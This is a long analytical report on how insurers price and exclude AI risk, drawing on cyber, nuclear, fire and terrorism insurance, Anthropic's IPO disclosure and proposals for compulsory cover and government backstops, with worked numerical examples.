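Cyber insurers usually assess customers with long questionnaires about safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. A company can truthfully say it uses this safeguard without having it on the accounts attackers most want. Because insurers learn so little from the answers, they set most premiums by revenue or industry and reward better security little or not at all. Discounts can reach 25%, according to the AIUC report, but a company paying $40,000 a year would save at most $10,000, which won't persuade it to buy a $100,000 security upgrade.

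Insurers could run more thorough tests, but brokers and customers prefer quick forms, and an insurer that asks for more may lose business to one that doesn't. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, this is why many insurers still rely on questionnaires they know are inaccurate.

Insurers also struggled to learn from cyberattacks. Companies didn't have to report most of them, and early policies covered little besides breaches of personal data, the one kind that state laws made companies disclose. Insurers' own claims files were often incomplete. The lawyers they provide to manage the response to an attack sometimes keep details of the victim's security out of the record, because those details could help someone suing the victim. So an insurer might pay for hundreds of ransomware attacks without learning which customers had multi-factor authentication. When ransomware surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers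 doubled or tripled many premiums only after the claims had arrived.

Schwarcz and Wolff think that insurers in this position end up limiting their customers' liability without making anyone safer. This could happen with AI. Suppose a lawyer suggests that the clinics put a $500 disclaimer on the chatbot's page. It halves the chance that an injured patient wins in court, but patients ignore it and get hurt just as often. The disclaimer and the nurse's checks both cut expected claims from $20,000 to $10,000, so the insurer can offer the same discount for either, and the clinics will choose the disclaimer.

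Some accounts of cyber insurance are more optimistic. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI site, credits insurers' requirements with improving protection across the industry, but gives no data. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Insurers may therefore have spread a useful precaution without knowing how useful it was. To settle whether insurance improves security, researchers would need to compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

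Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks, because AI systems are so varied and there is less agreement on how to make them safe. They make an exception for self-driving cars, since crashes are public and common enough to produce good data. AI might be easier in other respects. CSIS points out that companies could share records of AI accidents more freely, because reporting that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help attackers the way reporting a security flaw can. Testers can also run a chatbot through thousands of conversations without disrupting the customer's business.

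CSIS accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's account of what went wrong, but blames it on a lack of tools such as shared data, common standards and independent checks. This explanation is plausible, but competition helps explain why cyber insurers never built those tools, and AI insurers face the same competition. CSIS wants governments to create the tools instead. One of its proposals is to license independent organisations that verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the CSIS report.

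### Where insurers have made things safer

Nuclear power is a mixed precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, the commercial pool, covered reactor owners' liability before the Three Mile Island accident. Trout thinks the pool made a real effort to monitor its customers, but concedes that nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without it.

Oversight became stronger after the Three Mile Island accident, when reactor owners realised that one company's carelessness could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, though it once helped force out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the government regulator.

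Trout sees this as an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, and as a sign that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers. The evidence that insurers contributed is weaker. NRC staff credited the fall in estimated danger since the 1970s to equipment, training and oversight. Inspections, premiums and the threat of losing an operating licence affected the same reactors at the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate.

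Electricity and fire are better examples of insurers creating standards. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association's model codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them, but CSIS says they almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. Once a code is law, a builder can't avoid it by switching to a less demanding insurer, so it isn't undermined by the competition that weakened cyber insurance. CSIS doesn't estimate how many fires the codes prevented.

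The Closed Claims Project, which helped reduce deaths under anaesthesia, has the clearest results of these cases. It needed only old claims files that showed how patients were harmed, not discounts or inspections. Cyber insurers lacked comparable information, partly because their own lawyers kept it out of the files.

In all these cases, the improvements came largely through an institution that many insurers or companies shared. Car insurers also funded a shared institution, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Trout calls such cooperation the exception among insurers. An AI company is therefore unlikely to become much safer just because one insurer offers it a lower premium.

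### What AI insurers require

AIUC requires more than a cyber insurance questionnaire. According to CSIS, it insures only customers certified against AIUC-1, an auditable standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators check those customers every quarter. Such frequent checks leave less time for a dangerous model update to go unnoticed.

Other insurers ask for less, or for different things. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage-screening tool it insures. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, which is closer to how cyber insurance works and probably has similar weaknesses. Trout and colleagues recommend regular red teaming and, where it applies, chaos testing, deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest copes. They also want insurers to require a detailed technical report before paying large claims. This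 would address the problem of missing records in cyber insurance, if insurers were willing to overrule their lawyers.

Weil argues that AI companies shouldn't choose and pay their own verifiers, because before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of risky bonds shopped around for the credit rating agency that would give them the best grade. He is criticizing the licensed verifiers that CSIS supports, but any insurer that accepts outside audits also has to guard against companies shopping for a lenient auditor. CSIS replies that an insurer relying on an audit has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to reject a lenient one.

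No insurer appears to have published data showing that certified AI systems have fewer accidents than similar uncertified ones, or that their owners pay less for insurance. Insurers can hardly have caused the fall in incidents per use that AIUC calculated, because most of their exposure still comes from silent cover, which sets no conditions on AI.

Good data may take years to collect. Suppose certification halves a firm's yearly chance of a claim from 1% to 0.5%. A researcher would need to follow about 4,700 certified firms and 4,700 uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance. AIUC's own customers couldn't provide the uncertified group, since it requires all of them to have the certificate. And if careful firms are more likely to get certified, certified firms would have fewer accidents even if certification had no effect.

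### Do exclusions slow the use of AI?

CSIS argues that insurers are already regulating AI "by withdrawal". A growing number are securing the right to refuse cover, rather than offering it to companies that meet safety conditions. CSIS expects many businesses to treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, and warns that AI adoption will slow.

Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports refuse ships without liability cover, so the tankers had nowhere to unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. AI has no equivalent of a port authority that turns away companies without AI cover. The closest thing is a business customer that won't sign a contract until its supplier proves it has insurance. CSIS says this requirement is routine, and it could seriously hurt a small software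 company. But a customer that asks only for proof of a $2 million general liability policy may never learn that the policy excludes AI.

The evidence that firms hold back on AI because they lack insurance is weak. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Some might move faster if an insurer would pay for the errors, but others may be right to wait until the technology makes fewer of them. The Geneva Association found that more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers want cover tailored to AI, but this doesn't show that firms without it use less AI.

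CSIS also contrasts the United States with China, whose government issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for insurance as a whole. But that growth came before the guidelines, and premiums measure what companies spent on insurance, not how much AI they used.

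Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but this doesn't settle the matter in the other direction either, because most businesses still had silent cover then. The standard exclusions took effect only in January 2026. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about uninsurable AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a specialist market would develop as it had for cyber risks.

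Because policies come up for renewal on different dates, researchers could run a better test by comparing firms whose insurers had just added an AI exclusion with similar firms that hadn't renewed yet, to see whether AI use fell behind in the first group. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Researchers would also have to check whether the firms had noticed the exclusion.

Riedenstein agrees that insurers' retreat might slow adoption for a while, but thinks it could push the industry towards clearer safety standards. She also reports a warning from Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, that small European companies could lose out if insurance becomes too expensive or unavailable.

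An exclusion can make a company more careful even if no standards follow. If the clinics' insurer stopped covering the chatbot, the clinics would have to pay for a $1 million accident themselves, and the nurse's checks would be worth $10,000 a year to them again. But a clinic chain with only $200,000 to lose would gain $2,000 a year from the checks and would probably skip them. An injured patient could then recover at most $200,000.

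## Does insurance change how dangerous AI seems?

Insurance news can make AI seem safer or more dangerous. If a company has a policy for its AI system, customers may think an outside expert checked the system and was willing to risk money on it. If insurers refuse to cover AI, customers may think the experts are afraid of it. Either conclusion could be right, depending on how the insurers made their decisions.

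### How much a policy or a refusal reveals

Suppose again that half of the 1,000 chatbot firms are careful, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a claim, and half are careless, with a 1.5% chance. A patient who knows that a clinic's chatbot is insured should draw a different conclusion for each of these insurers:

| How the insurer chooses its customers | Careful firms among those insured | Average yearly chance of a claim |
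|---|---|---|
| Tests every chatbot, and turns away 80% of careless firms and 10% of careful ones | 82% | 0.68% |
| Sells to everyone, and everyone buys | 50% | 1% |
| Charges everyone the same, so half of the careful firms don't buy | 33% | 1.17% |

Because of adverse selection, the chatbots that the third insurer covers are more dangerous than average. A patient who reads a notice on the clinics' website usually can't tell which of these insurers sold the policy.

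News that insurers refuse to cover AI agents is also hard to interpret, because they may refuse only because the technology is new. Suppose a newspaper reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents are very dangerous. If insurers would refuse to cover a very dangerous technology 95% of the time and a merely new one 5% of the time, the news should raise the reader's estimate to 68%. If they would refuse to cover a merely new one 60% of the time, the estimate should rise to only 15%.

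The second case seems closer to the AI market, where companies such as AIG adopt standard exclusions automatically. Insurers also exclude dangers they understand well. For example, ordinary American home insurance policies exclude floods, although insurers know fairly well where floods happen.

### Beck's boundary

Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who developed the theory of the "risk society", argued that private insurers' refusal to provide cover marks the boundary between risks that a modern society can manage and hazards that it has created but can't control. For example, engineers may call a nuclear reactor safe, but insurers, who have their own money at stake, won't cover the worst accident.

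Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, writes that the new hazards have causes and effects that aren't confined to one place, consequences that nobody can calculate, and damage that money can't make up for. He thought earlier industrial societies could live with accidents partly because they could compensate the victims. Following the French scholar François Ewald, he argues that once compensation is impossible, people try to prevent even dangers that nobody has proved to exist.

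The worst AI accidents closely match this description. Firms in many countries use the same few models, experts disagree widely about the chance of a disaster, and no payment could make up for a pandemic that killed a million people. But insurers refuse only some AI losses and cover others, such as those from chatbots that invent refund policies, so AI as a whole falls on neither side of Beck's boundary.

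Other sociologists have questioned whether the boundary is fixed. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how insurers dealt with terrorism and concluded that their findings challenged many of Beck's claims. They call the insurance industry a central bulwark against uncertainty but say it can also create uncertainty. Insurers consider possible windfall profits as well as possible catastrophes, and their decisions can cause shortages of cover and exclude some customers.

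After September 11, an observer could have found evidence both that terrorism was insurable and that it wasn't. Insurers offered O'Hare Airport only $150 million of terrorism cover, for $6.9 million a year (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2005). That premium rate, 4.6%, is very high, but insurers were still willing to price a danger that the sociologist Ulrich Beck considered incalculable. Meanwhile, they warned that private companies couldn't insure terrorism alone. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which later wrote the standard AI exclusions, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism.

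Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, adds that worries about uninsurable catastrophes have helped produce new ways of financing them, such as catastrophe bonds. Beck's supporters could answer that governments had to support terrorism insurance before the market recovered, so private insurers never covered the worst losses on their own.

Both sides have a point, because an insurer's refusal to offer coverage depends mostly on the size of the possible loss. An insurer with $10 billion can't promise to pay $10 trillion, whether the chance of having to pay is one in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic's warning about insurers' capacity is therefore mainly evidence of how large an AI catastrophe could be.

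### Do insured people feel safer?

Some psychologists think having insurance makes a misfortune seem less likely as well as less expensive. In *Insurance, risk, and magical thinking*, Tykocinski (2008) asked train passengers in Israel, all of whom had health insurance, to rate their chances of needing surgery and other medical care in the next five years. Passengers who answered a question about their insurance before giving their ratings thought medical problems were less likely than those who answered it afterwards. In a later experiment, people who couldn't buy travel insurance thought travel mishaps were more likely than insured people did.

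Van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg (2013), in *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events*, repeated the train experiment three times and found no such effect on health worries. The table shows how likely people thought a serious operation was, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Participants | People analysed | Average rating if reminded of their insurance first | Average rating if reminded afterwards |
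|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychology students | 35 | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| Dutch commuters at a station | 62 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| Americans recruited online | 354 | 1.74 | 1.75 |

The first study was too small to prove much, but the third had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect half as large as Tykocinski's.

Van Wolferen and colleagues did find some support for a related idea, that people feel they are tempting fate when they skip a precaution. Students who imagined skipping the reading for a class rated their chance of being called on at 6.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.2 for students who imagined doing the reading. In a second experiment, the gap was about half as large and not statistically significant in the main test.

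Tykocinski (2013) replied in *The insurance effect* that the researchers had overlooked the setting. Her passengers had 80 minutes on a train to think, while the Dutch commuters were standing at a station. Students may also worry too little about surgery for a reminder of their insurance to calm them. She fairly objected that the Dutch team hadn't tried to repeat her laboratory experiments. But the travel experiment compared insured people with people who had failed to get insurance, so it can't show whether the first group felt protected or the second felt exposed.

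In a new experiment, Tykocinski's team telephoned 135 Israelis who owned government-issued gas masks and asked about the chance of an Iranian attack within three years. Those first asked about their mask rated the chance at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the others rated it at 6.3. This is a large effect, given that owning a mask can't make an attack less likely.

Robert Schindler of Rutgers University and three colleagues later ran four experiments with 1,923 people, described in *Magical thinking and insurance* (Young, 2022). Some participants read that they had insurance and others read nothing about it, so that neither group would feel it was tempting fate. In one experiment, participants imagined moving house with a treasured possession, and those with shipping insurance thought loss or damage less likely. In another, insurance had this effect when the insurer was reputable but not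 when it was poorly rated. Insured participants also had fewer worried thoughts about a mishap, and people tend to judge an event less likely when they think about it less.

These experiments suggest that insurance sometimes makes a risk feel smaller when people are already picturing a loss that matters to them. A simple reminder doesn't reliably have this effect, and most of the positive results come from imagined situations.

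All of these experiments also measure how people feel about their own protection. In the chatbot example, the clinics hold the policy and the patients face the danger, so any false sense of safety would mainly affect the clinics' managers, which could weaken the insurer's defences against moral hazard. Suppose the policy has a $900,000 deductible, so that the nurse's spot checks save the clinics $9,000 a year and cost $8,000. A manager who felt that accidents were 15% less likely than they really are would estimate the saving at $7,650 and stop the checks.

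If people do feel they are tempting fate without insurance, an AI exclusion may frighten a business more than a policy would reassure it, provided someone there has read the exclusion. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, two of the researchers behind the four experiments advise insurers not to use slogans that imply a policy can prevent harm. That advice would also apply to an insurer that advertised "safe AI" while selling only compensation after an accident.

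### What house prices show

House prices can show what people believe outside a laboratory, because buyers pay less for homes they expect to flood. But a higher insurance premium lowers a home's value even if nobody's beliefs change. If flood insurance on a $500,000 house rises by $1,000 a year, and buyers value a permanent yearly cost at 20 times its annual amount, the house loses $20,000, or 4% of its value.

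In *Climate Risk and Beliefs in New York Floodplains* (2020), the economists Matthew Gibson and Jamie Mullins used New York City home sales from 2003 to 2017 to separate the effect of insurance costs on prices from the effect of buyers' beliefs about flood risk. Prices fell after Congress passed a law to raise federal flood premiums, after Hurricane Sandy, and after the government published new flood maps. Homes that Sandy had not flooded but that the new maps placed in the floodplain lost 11% of their value. Using a model to remove the cost of insurance, they estimated that the maps had changed buyers' beliefs much more than the premium increases had.

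The estimate depends on the model, and buyers had good reason to ignore these premiums because Congress set the rules for them and reversed many of the increases in 2014. Buyers might have learned more from a premium based on a private insurer's own estimate of the risk. Still, the comparison suggests that telling people about a danger directly can change their minds more than changing the price of insurance against it.

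Insurers' withdrawals from wildfire-prone areas are harder to interpret. In 2023 State Farm stopped accepting new applications for home insurance in California, blaming rising construction costs, expensive reinsurance and its growing exposure to catastrophes. Insurers there also need the state's approval to raise rates. An insurer that expects $3,000 of claims a year on a house and needs a premium of $4,800 will leave if the state allows only $4,000. It could come back if the state allowed a higher price, even if the danger of fire stayed the same. A buyer who took its departure as news about wildfires would be partly wrong.

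### Can a price calm a fear?

The psychologist Paul Slovic helped explain why the public and experts often disagree about danger. In surveys by him and his colleagues, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year, but the public's ratings depended on other qualities too.

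Slovic grouped most of these qualities under two headings. People dread a hazard that seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once, or harms those who don't benefit from it. They also worry about hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by scientists. Dread was more strongly linked to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

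A premium mostly reflects the chance of a loss multiplied by its cost, which is much closer to how experts judge risk than to how the public does. An accurate premium might make AI less mysterious, since it would show that somebody had studied the accidents and could estimate their cost. This might ease the fear that a chatbot will get a bill wrong, for example. It would do little for somebody who fears that AI agents will escape human control. That person already knows that the harm could be huge, and the price of $500 million of cover leaves out nearly all of it.

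### Reassuring customers, regulators and investors

Trout and colleagues hope insurers will help people trust AI, but most evidence on AI insurance concerns why businesses want it. For example, in the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers, demand was especially strong among firms that had already had severe AI failures, according to Risk & Insurance's *Businesses Want to Insure Against AI Risks as Adoption Soars* (2025).

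This suggests that AI accidents lead firms to seek insurance, although firms with severe failures may already have been using AI more heavily. It doesn't show whether firms think AI is safer after buying insurance. The survey also leaves out firms that avoid generative AI, which may include those most afraid of it. Insurance Portal cites a separate 2025 global survey in which 71% of businesses used generative AI in at least one part of their work, so 29% did not.

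The closest evidence about ordinary users concerns certification labels. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) that labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when mistakes would be serious. In interviews, people thought labels could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well a model worked. An insurance notice might have a similar effect, but a label usually describes an audit, and an insurance policy may not involve one. Researchers could test this by showing patients the same chatbot with an insurance notice, an audit label, both or neither, and asking how likely they think a dangerous answer is.

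Companies already ask software suppliers for proof of insurance because they want to know there will be money if something goes wrong. Their purchasing staff could easily treat that proof as a safety check too, since it may be the only document in the file that didn't come from the supplier.

Insurance premiums have also been used to argue that a technology is dangerous. Denenberg did this at the Three Mile Island licensing hearing, but the plant still got its licence.

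### Why investors bought Anthropic's shares

Investors had more than three weeks to read Anthropic's insurance warning before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

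The sale shows that a warning about scarce insurance didn't scare investors away, but it reveals little about how dangerous they think AI is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The two sentences on scarce cover quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* contain about 75 words, or 0.1% of the section. Elsewhere in the section, CBS News reports, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who were comfortable with that warning were unlikely to sell because insurance was scarce.

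Heavy orders can also exaggerate demand. An investor who wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a sixth of its order will order $600 million. If everyone does this, orders are six times the supply even though investors want only the shares on sale. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the shares on offer were only about 6% of the company, so scarcity could support the price. Investors who thought the company too dangerous could stay away, and the order book wouldn't reflect their opinion.

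Insurance also makes little difference to a company as large as Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, counting shares it may still issue. Trout thinks the most catastrophe cover available is roughly $500 million. Even if Anthropic could buy that much and were certain to claim all of it, the payment would equal 0.03% of the company's value. A sensible investor could therefore ignore the warning while believing that a catastrophe was quite likely.

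The danger itself may not show up in the share price either. If investors thought there was a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, and counted ten years of that risk, they would pay about 1% less for the shares, a much smaller change than the 13% fall from the opening price on the first day alone. Shareholders also lose no more than they invested, even if the disaster does $1 trillion of damage to other people. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to the public, and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus covering them.

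Researchers could learn more from companies that were already listed when insurance news arrived. If several software companies announced on different dates that their insurers had excluded AI from their policies, researchers could compare each company's share price over the next few days with those of similar companies. Even then, a fall might reflect the cost of uninsured lawsuits rather than a new belief about how often AI fails, just as house prices can fall because flood insurance costs more.

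### Small policies and big accidents

Some people worry that the public will wrongly take a small insurance policy as proof that an AI system is safe. That would require people to notice the policy and treat it as evidence of safety. They could easily be wrong to treat it that way, because a policy that costs a few hundred dollars can't pay for a serious examination of the system. It is plausible that they would, since people in Schindler's experiments felt safer after reading about cover from a good insurer, even though the insurer's reputation had nothing to do with whether the movers would drop the box.

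The first condition is the least likely, at least among the public. Hunton's lawyers wrote in Bloomberg Law that Anthropic's insurance disclosures drew far less attention than the demand for its shares. They advise companies on insurance, so they have a reason to promote the subject, but their observation fits how the sale went. Purchasing departments routinely ask for proof of insurance, so they are more likely than patients to be misled. A certificate that listed the coverage limit, the AI exclusions and the date of any test would make that mistake less likely.

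Accidents get much more public attention than insurance does. Slovic's main example of an accident whose effects went far beyond its direct harm was Three Mile Island. It killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and enormous costs for the whole nuclear industry. He thought people treated it as a warning about a technology they didn't understand. By then, reactor owners' limited insurance had been public for two decades, and opponents of nuclear power had often pointed to it, with far less effect.

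The break-in at Hugging Face and lawsuits such as the Wans' can influence opinion of AI without any action by insurers. People who hear about them learn what went wrong and who was hurt, neither of which appears in a report about exclusion forms. Insurance news also tends to follow accidents, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Pollsters could measure it better by randomly assigning people to read about an exclusion, an accident, or neither before asking them about AI.

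Advertised insurance might matter more after an accident than before it. Beck thought that when scientists, companies and governments promise safety, each accident looks like a broken promise, and the public starts to see those who made it as a source of danger. If the clinics had told patients that an insurer covered the chatbot, and the chatbot then gave a patient the wrong dose, patients might lose trust in both the insurer and the clinics. An insurance notice would then be less useful to the next company that put one on its website.

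## Would compulsory insurance or a government backstop give a truer price?

Private insurers price some everyday AI mistakes but exclude most of the harm that people fear from frontier AI. Governments could change this by making developers buy cover, or by promising to pay the losses that insurers can't (a backstop). Either policy could help victims and might make developers more careful. Both would also change premiums, which could become a better or worse measure of AI's dangers depending on the policy's design.

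### Two designs for compulsory insurance

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He hopes the scrutiny that comes with insurance would make developers invest in safety. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which could help with his proposal to charge developers for near misses, because the damages might be more than a developer could pay by itself.

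Compulsory insurance changes what a premium measures because careful firms can't opt out. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot firms, the careful half refused to pay a flat $16,000, so the insurer had to charge the careless half about $23,100. If every firm had to buy a policy, the premium would stay at $16,000 and reflect the average danger of all 1,000 firms, but it still wouldn't show which firms were careful.

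Trout compares a mandate he considers badly designed with one he favours:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small accidents | Named catastrophes, which insurers can't exclude |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
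| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | High rating required |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers and make only a modest effort to estimate the risk before claims arrive. Insurers with weak finances might undercut the others. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would insure themselves through captives. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and even if it didn't, catastrophes would be a small part of a small policy. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group to study catastrophes.

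Trout judges the mandates by how much harm each would prevent. The broad mandate looks better as a source of prices. He expects it to push insurers to exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell AI cover separately, so many firms that now have silent cover would see a price for their AI risk for the first time. Some of the first prices would be too low, but claims would arrive within a few years and insurers could correct the prices.

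The narrow mandate would produce fewer prices, but they would cover much larger dangers. The two developers described earlier each have a 1% yearly chance of an accident. The first developer's accident would cost $500 million, while the second's is equally likely to cost $500 million or to cause a $10 trillion pandemic. With a $100 million limit, an insurer expects to pay $1 million a year for each developer. With a $2 billion limit, it expects to pay $5 million a year for the first and $12.5 million for the second. The higher limit gives the insurer a reason to find out which developer is more dangerous, although the difference in premiums would still be tiny compared with the difference in expected harm.

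### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

One objection to the narrow mandate is that no one would sell the required insurance, so the law would stop frontier development. Trout agrees that ordinary insurers probably won't offer one developer much more than $500 million in cover. He says halting AI development for lack of insurance would be "a pyrrhic victory".

Trout's solution is to make developers or insurers pool their money. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) suggests that the government could help simply by signalling that it won't oppose the mutual. American law already exempts insurers from many federal competition rules, although the mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out a developer.

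If the developers didn't cooperate, the government could force insurers to form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk none of them wants to cover alone. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual, so the threat of a pool should encourage developers to set up a mutual. The nuclear power industry has both a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

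Either institution would have a better reason than a general insurer to study AI catastrophes, because it would have no other business. Its premiums would still be hard to interpret. If five developers each bought a $2 billion limit from a mutual at 8%, they would pay $800 million in total. If the mutual returned $300 million after a quiet year, the net price would be 5%. The mutual's members would also share an interest in believing that their industry is safe. Trout would require the mutual to have a high rating from an agency that assesses insurers' finances, which would make it harder to charge too little.

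A compulsory pool would have no competitors, so it could charge too much. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that governments could regulate its premiums. That would protect developers, but the price would then depend partly on what the regulator thought was fair.

A $2 billion limit would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the rates insurers quoted to Trout for smaller policies, which were 6% to 10% of the limit. The largest developers could afford that, and Trout suggests that smaller ones could be allowed to buy less cover. A bigger weakness of his plan is that developers might take years to set up a mutual with enough money to pay a $2 billion claim, and a law that took effect before then could still stop them from working. The developers it stopped would not necessarily be the most dangerous ones, since insurers refuse this cover mainly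 because the possible loss is so large.

CSIS also doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. A faulty AI model could harm customers of thousands of businesses with no common regulator. This objection is stronger against a broad mandate than against Trout's narrow one, which would apply only to the few companies that build the models. But even a narrow mandate needs a clear rule for when thousands of scattered losses count as one catastrophe.

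### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and it has since extended the act to the end of 2065. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers | Up to $500 million per site |
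| Second | All reactor owners, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Above that | Congress decides | Not fixed in advance |

If the first two layers might not be enough, the owners can owe another 5% of the second-layer amount, about $7.9 million per reactor.

Owners pay a premium in advance only for the first layer. In 2025 that premium averaged about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, a rate of 0.22%. An outsider can try to estimate the chance of an accident from that rate, as Denenberg did in the 1970s. The same method doesn't work for the second layer, above $500 million, because owners pay for it only if an accident happens. Even then, an owner owes no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

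The second layer also doesn't charge owners according to how safe their own reactors are. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole $15 billion. An owner who halves that chance at one reactor saves the industry $75,000 a year in expected payments, but only about $790 of that is its own saving. The rest goes to the other owners, so owners have a reason to inspect each other's plants, as they have done since Three Mile Island. This arrangement may make reactors safer without producing a price for the risk of a large accident.

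No accident covered by the Price-Anderson Act has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. If an accident cost more than the act's liability limit, Congress would have to approve any payments above it, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

### What a free backstop does to the premium

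The United States set up its terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after insurers withdrew from the market. The government shares losses with insurers once the Treasury certifies an attack. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of policy covered. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until the programme's total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $700 million loss would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million.

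Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can later recover some of its money through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

A similar backstop for AI could hide most of the danger. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident and a 0.2% chance of a $20 billion one. Private insurers spend half of their premiums on claims, and the government either covers everything above $500 million for free or charges a fee equal to its expected payments. The last column shows the price if the chance of the $20 billion accident doubles to 0.4%:

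| Arrangement | Yearly price now | Yearly price if the danger doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Private cover up to $20 billion | $90 million | $170 million |
| Private cover up to $500 million, free backstop | $12 million | $14 million |
| Private cover up to $500 million, backstop with a fee | $51 million | $92 million |

With a free backstop, the developer pays a premium of $12 million, although its accidents are expected to cost $45 million a year. If it then doubles its chance of a catastrophe, its premium rises by only a sixth. An outsider who didn't know about the backstop might conclude that the developer was fairly safe and had barely changed. The premium accurately prices the first $500 million of losses, but people could easily mistake it for the price of all the developer's risk.

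The table makes the fully private policy look better than it is, because nobody sells $20 billion of cover to one AI company. Defenders of backstops point out that without one there may be no policy and therefore no price. After September 11, banks wouldn't lend for some large construction projects without terrorism cover, and airlines couldn't meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Trout and colleagues credit the government programme with giving insurers the confidence to return. If insurers will sell the first $500 million of AI cover only with a backstop, the $12 million premium gives more information than a market in which every insurer refuses.

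### Is a liability cap a subsidy?

The Price-Anderson Act also limits what reactor owners can owe. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* describes this as an exchange in which owners accept all liability to the public after an extraordinary accident and give up most of their legal defences, and the law caps the amount they owe.

For AI, this exchange would make smaller accidents more expensive for developers and larger ones cheaper. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident and a 0.05% chance of a $100 billion one, and that courts would find it careless in four accidents out of ten. The expected harm is $60 million a year. The table shows the developer's expected bill:

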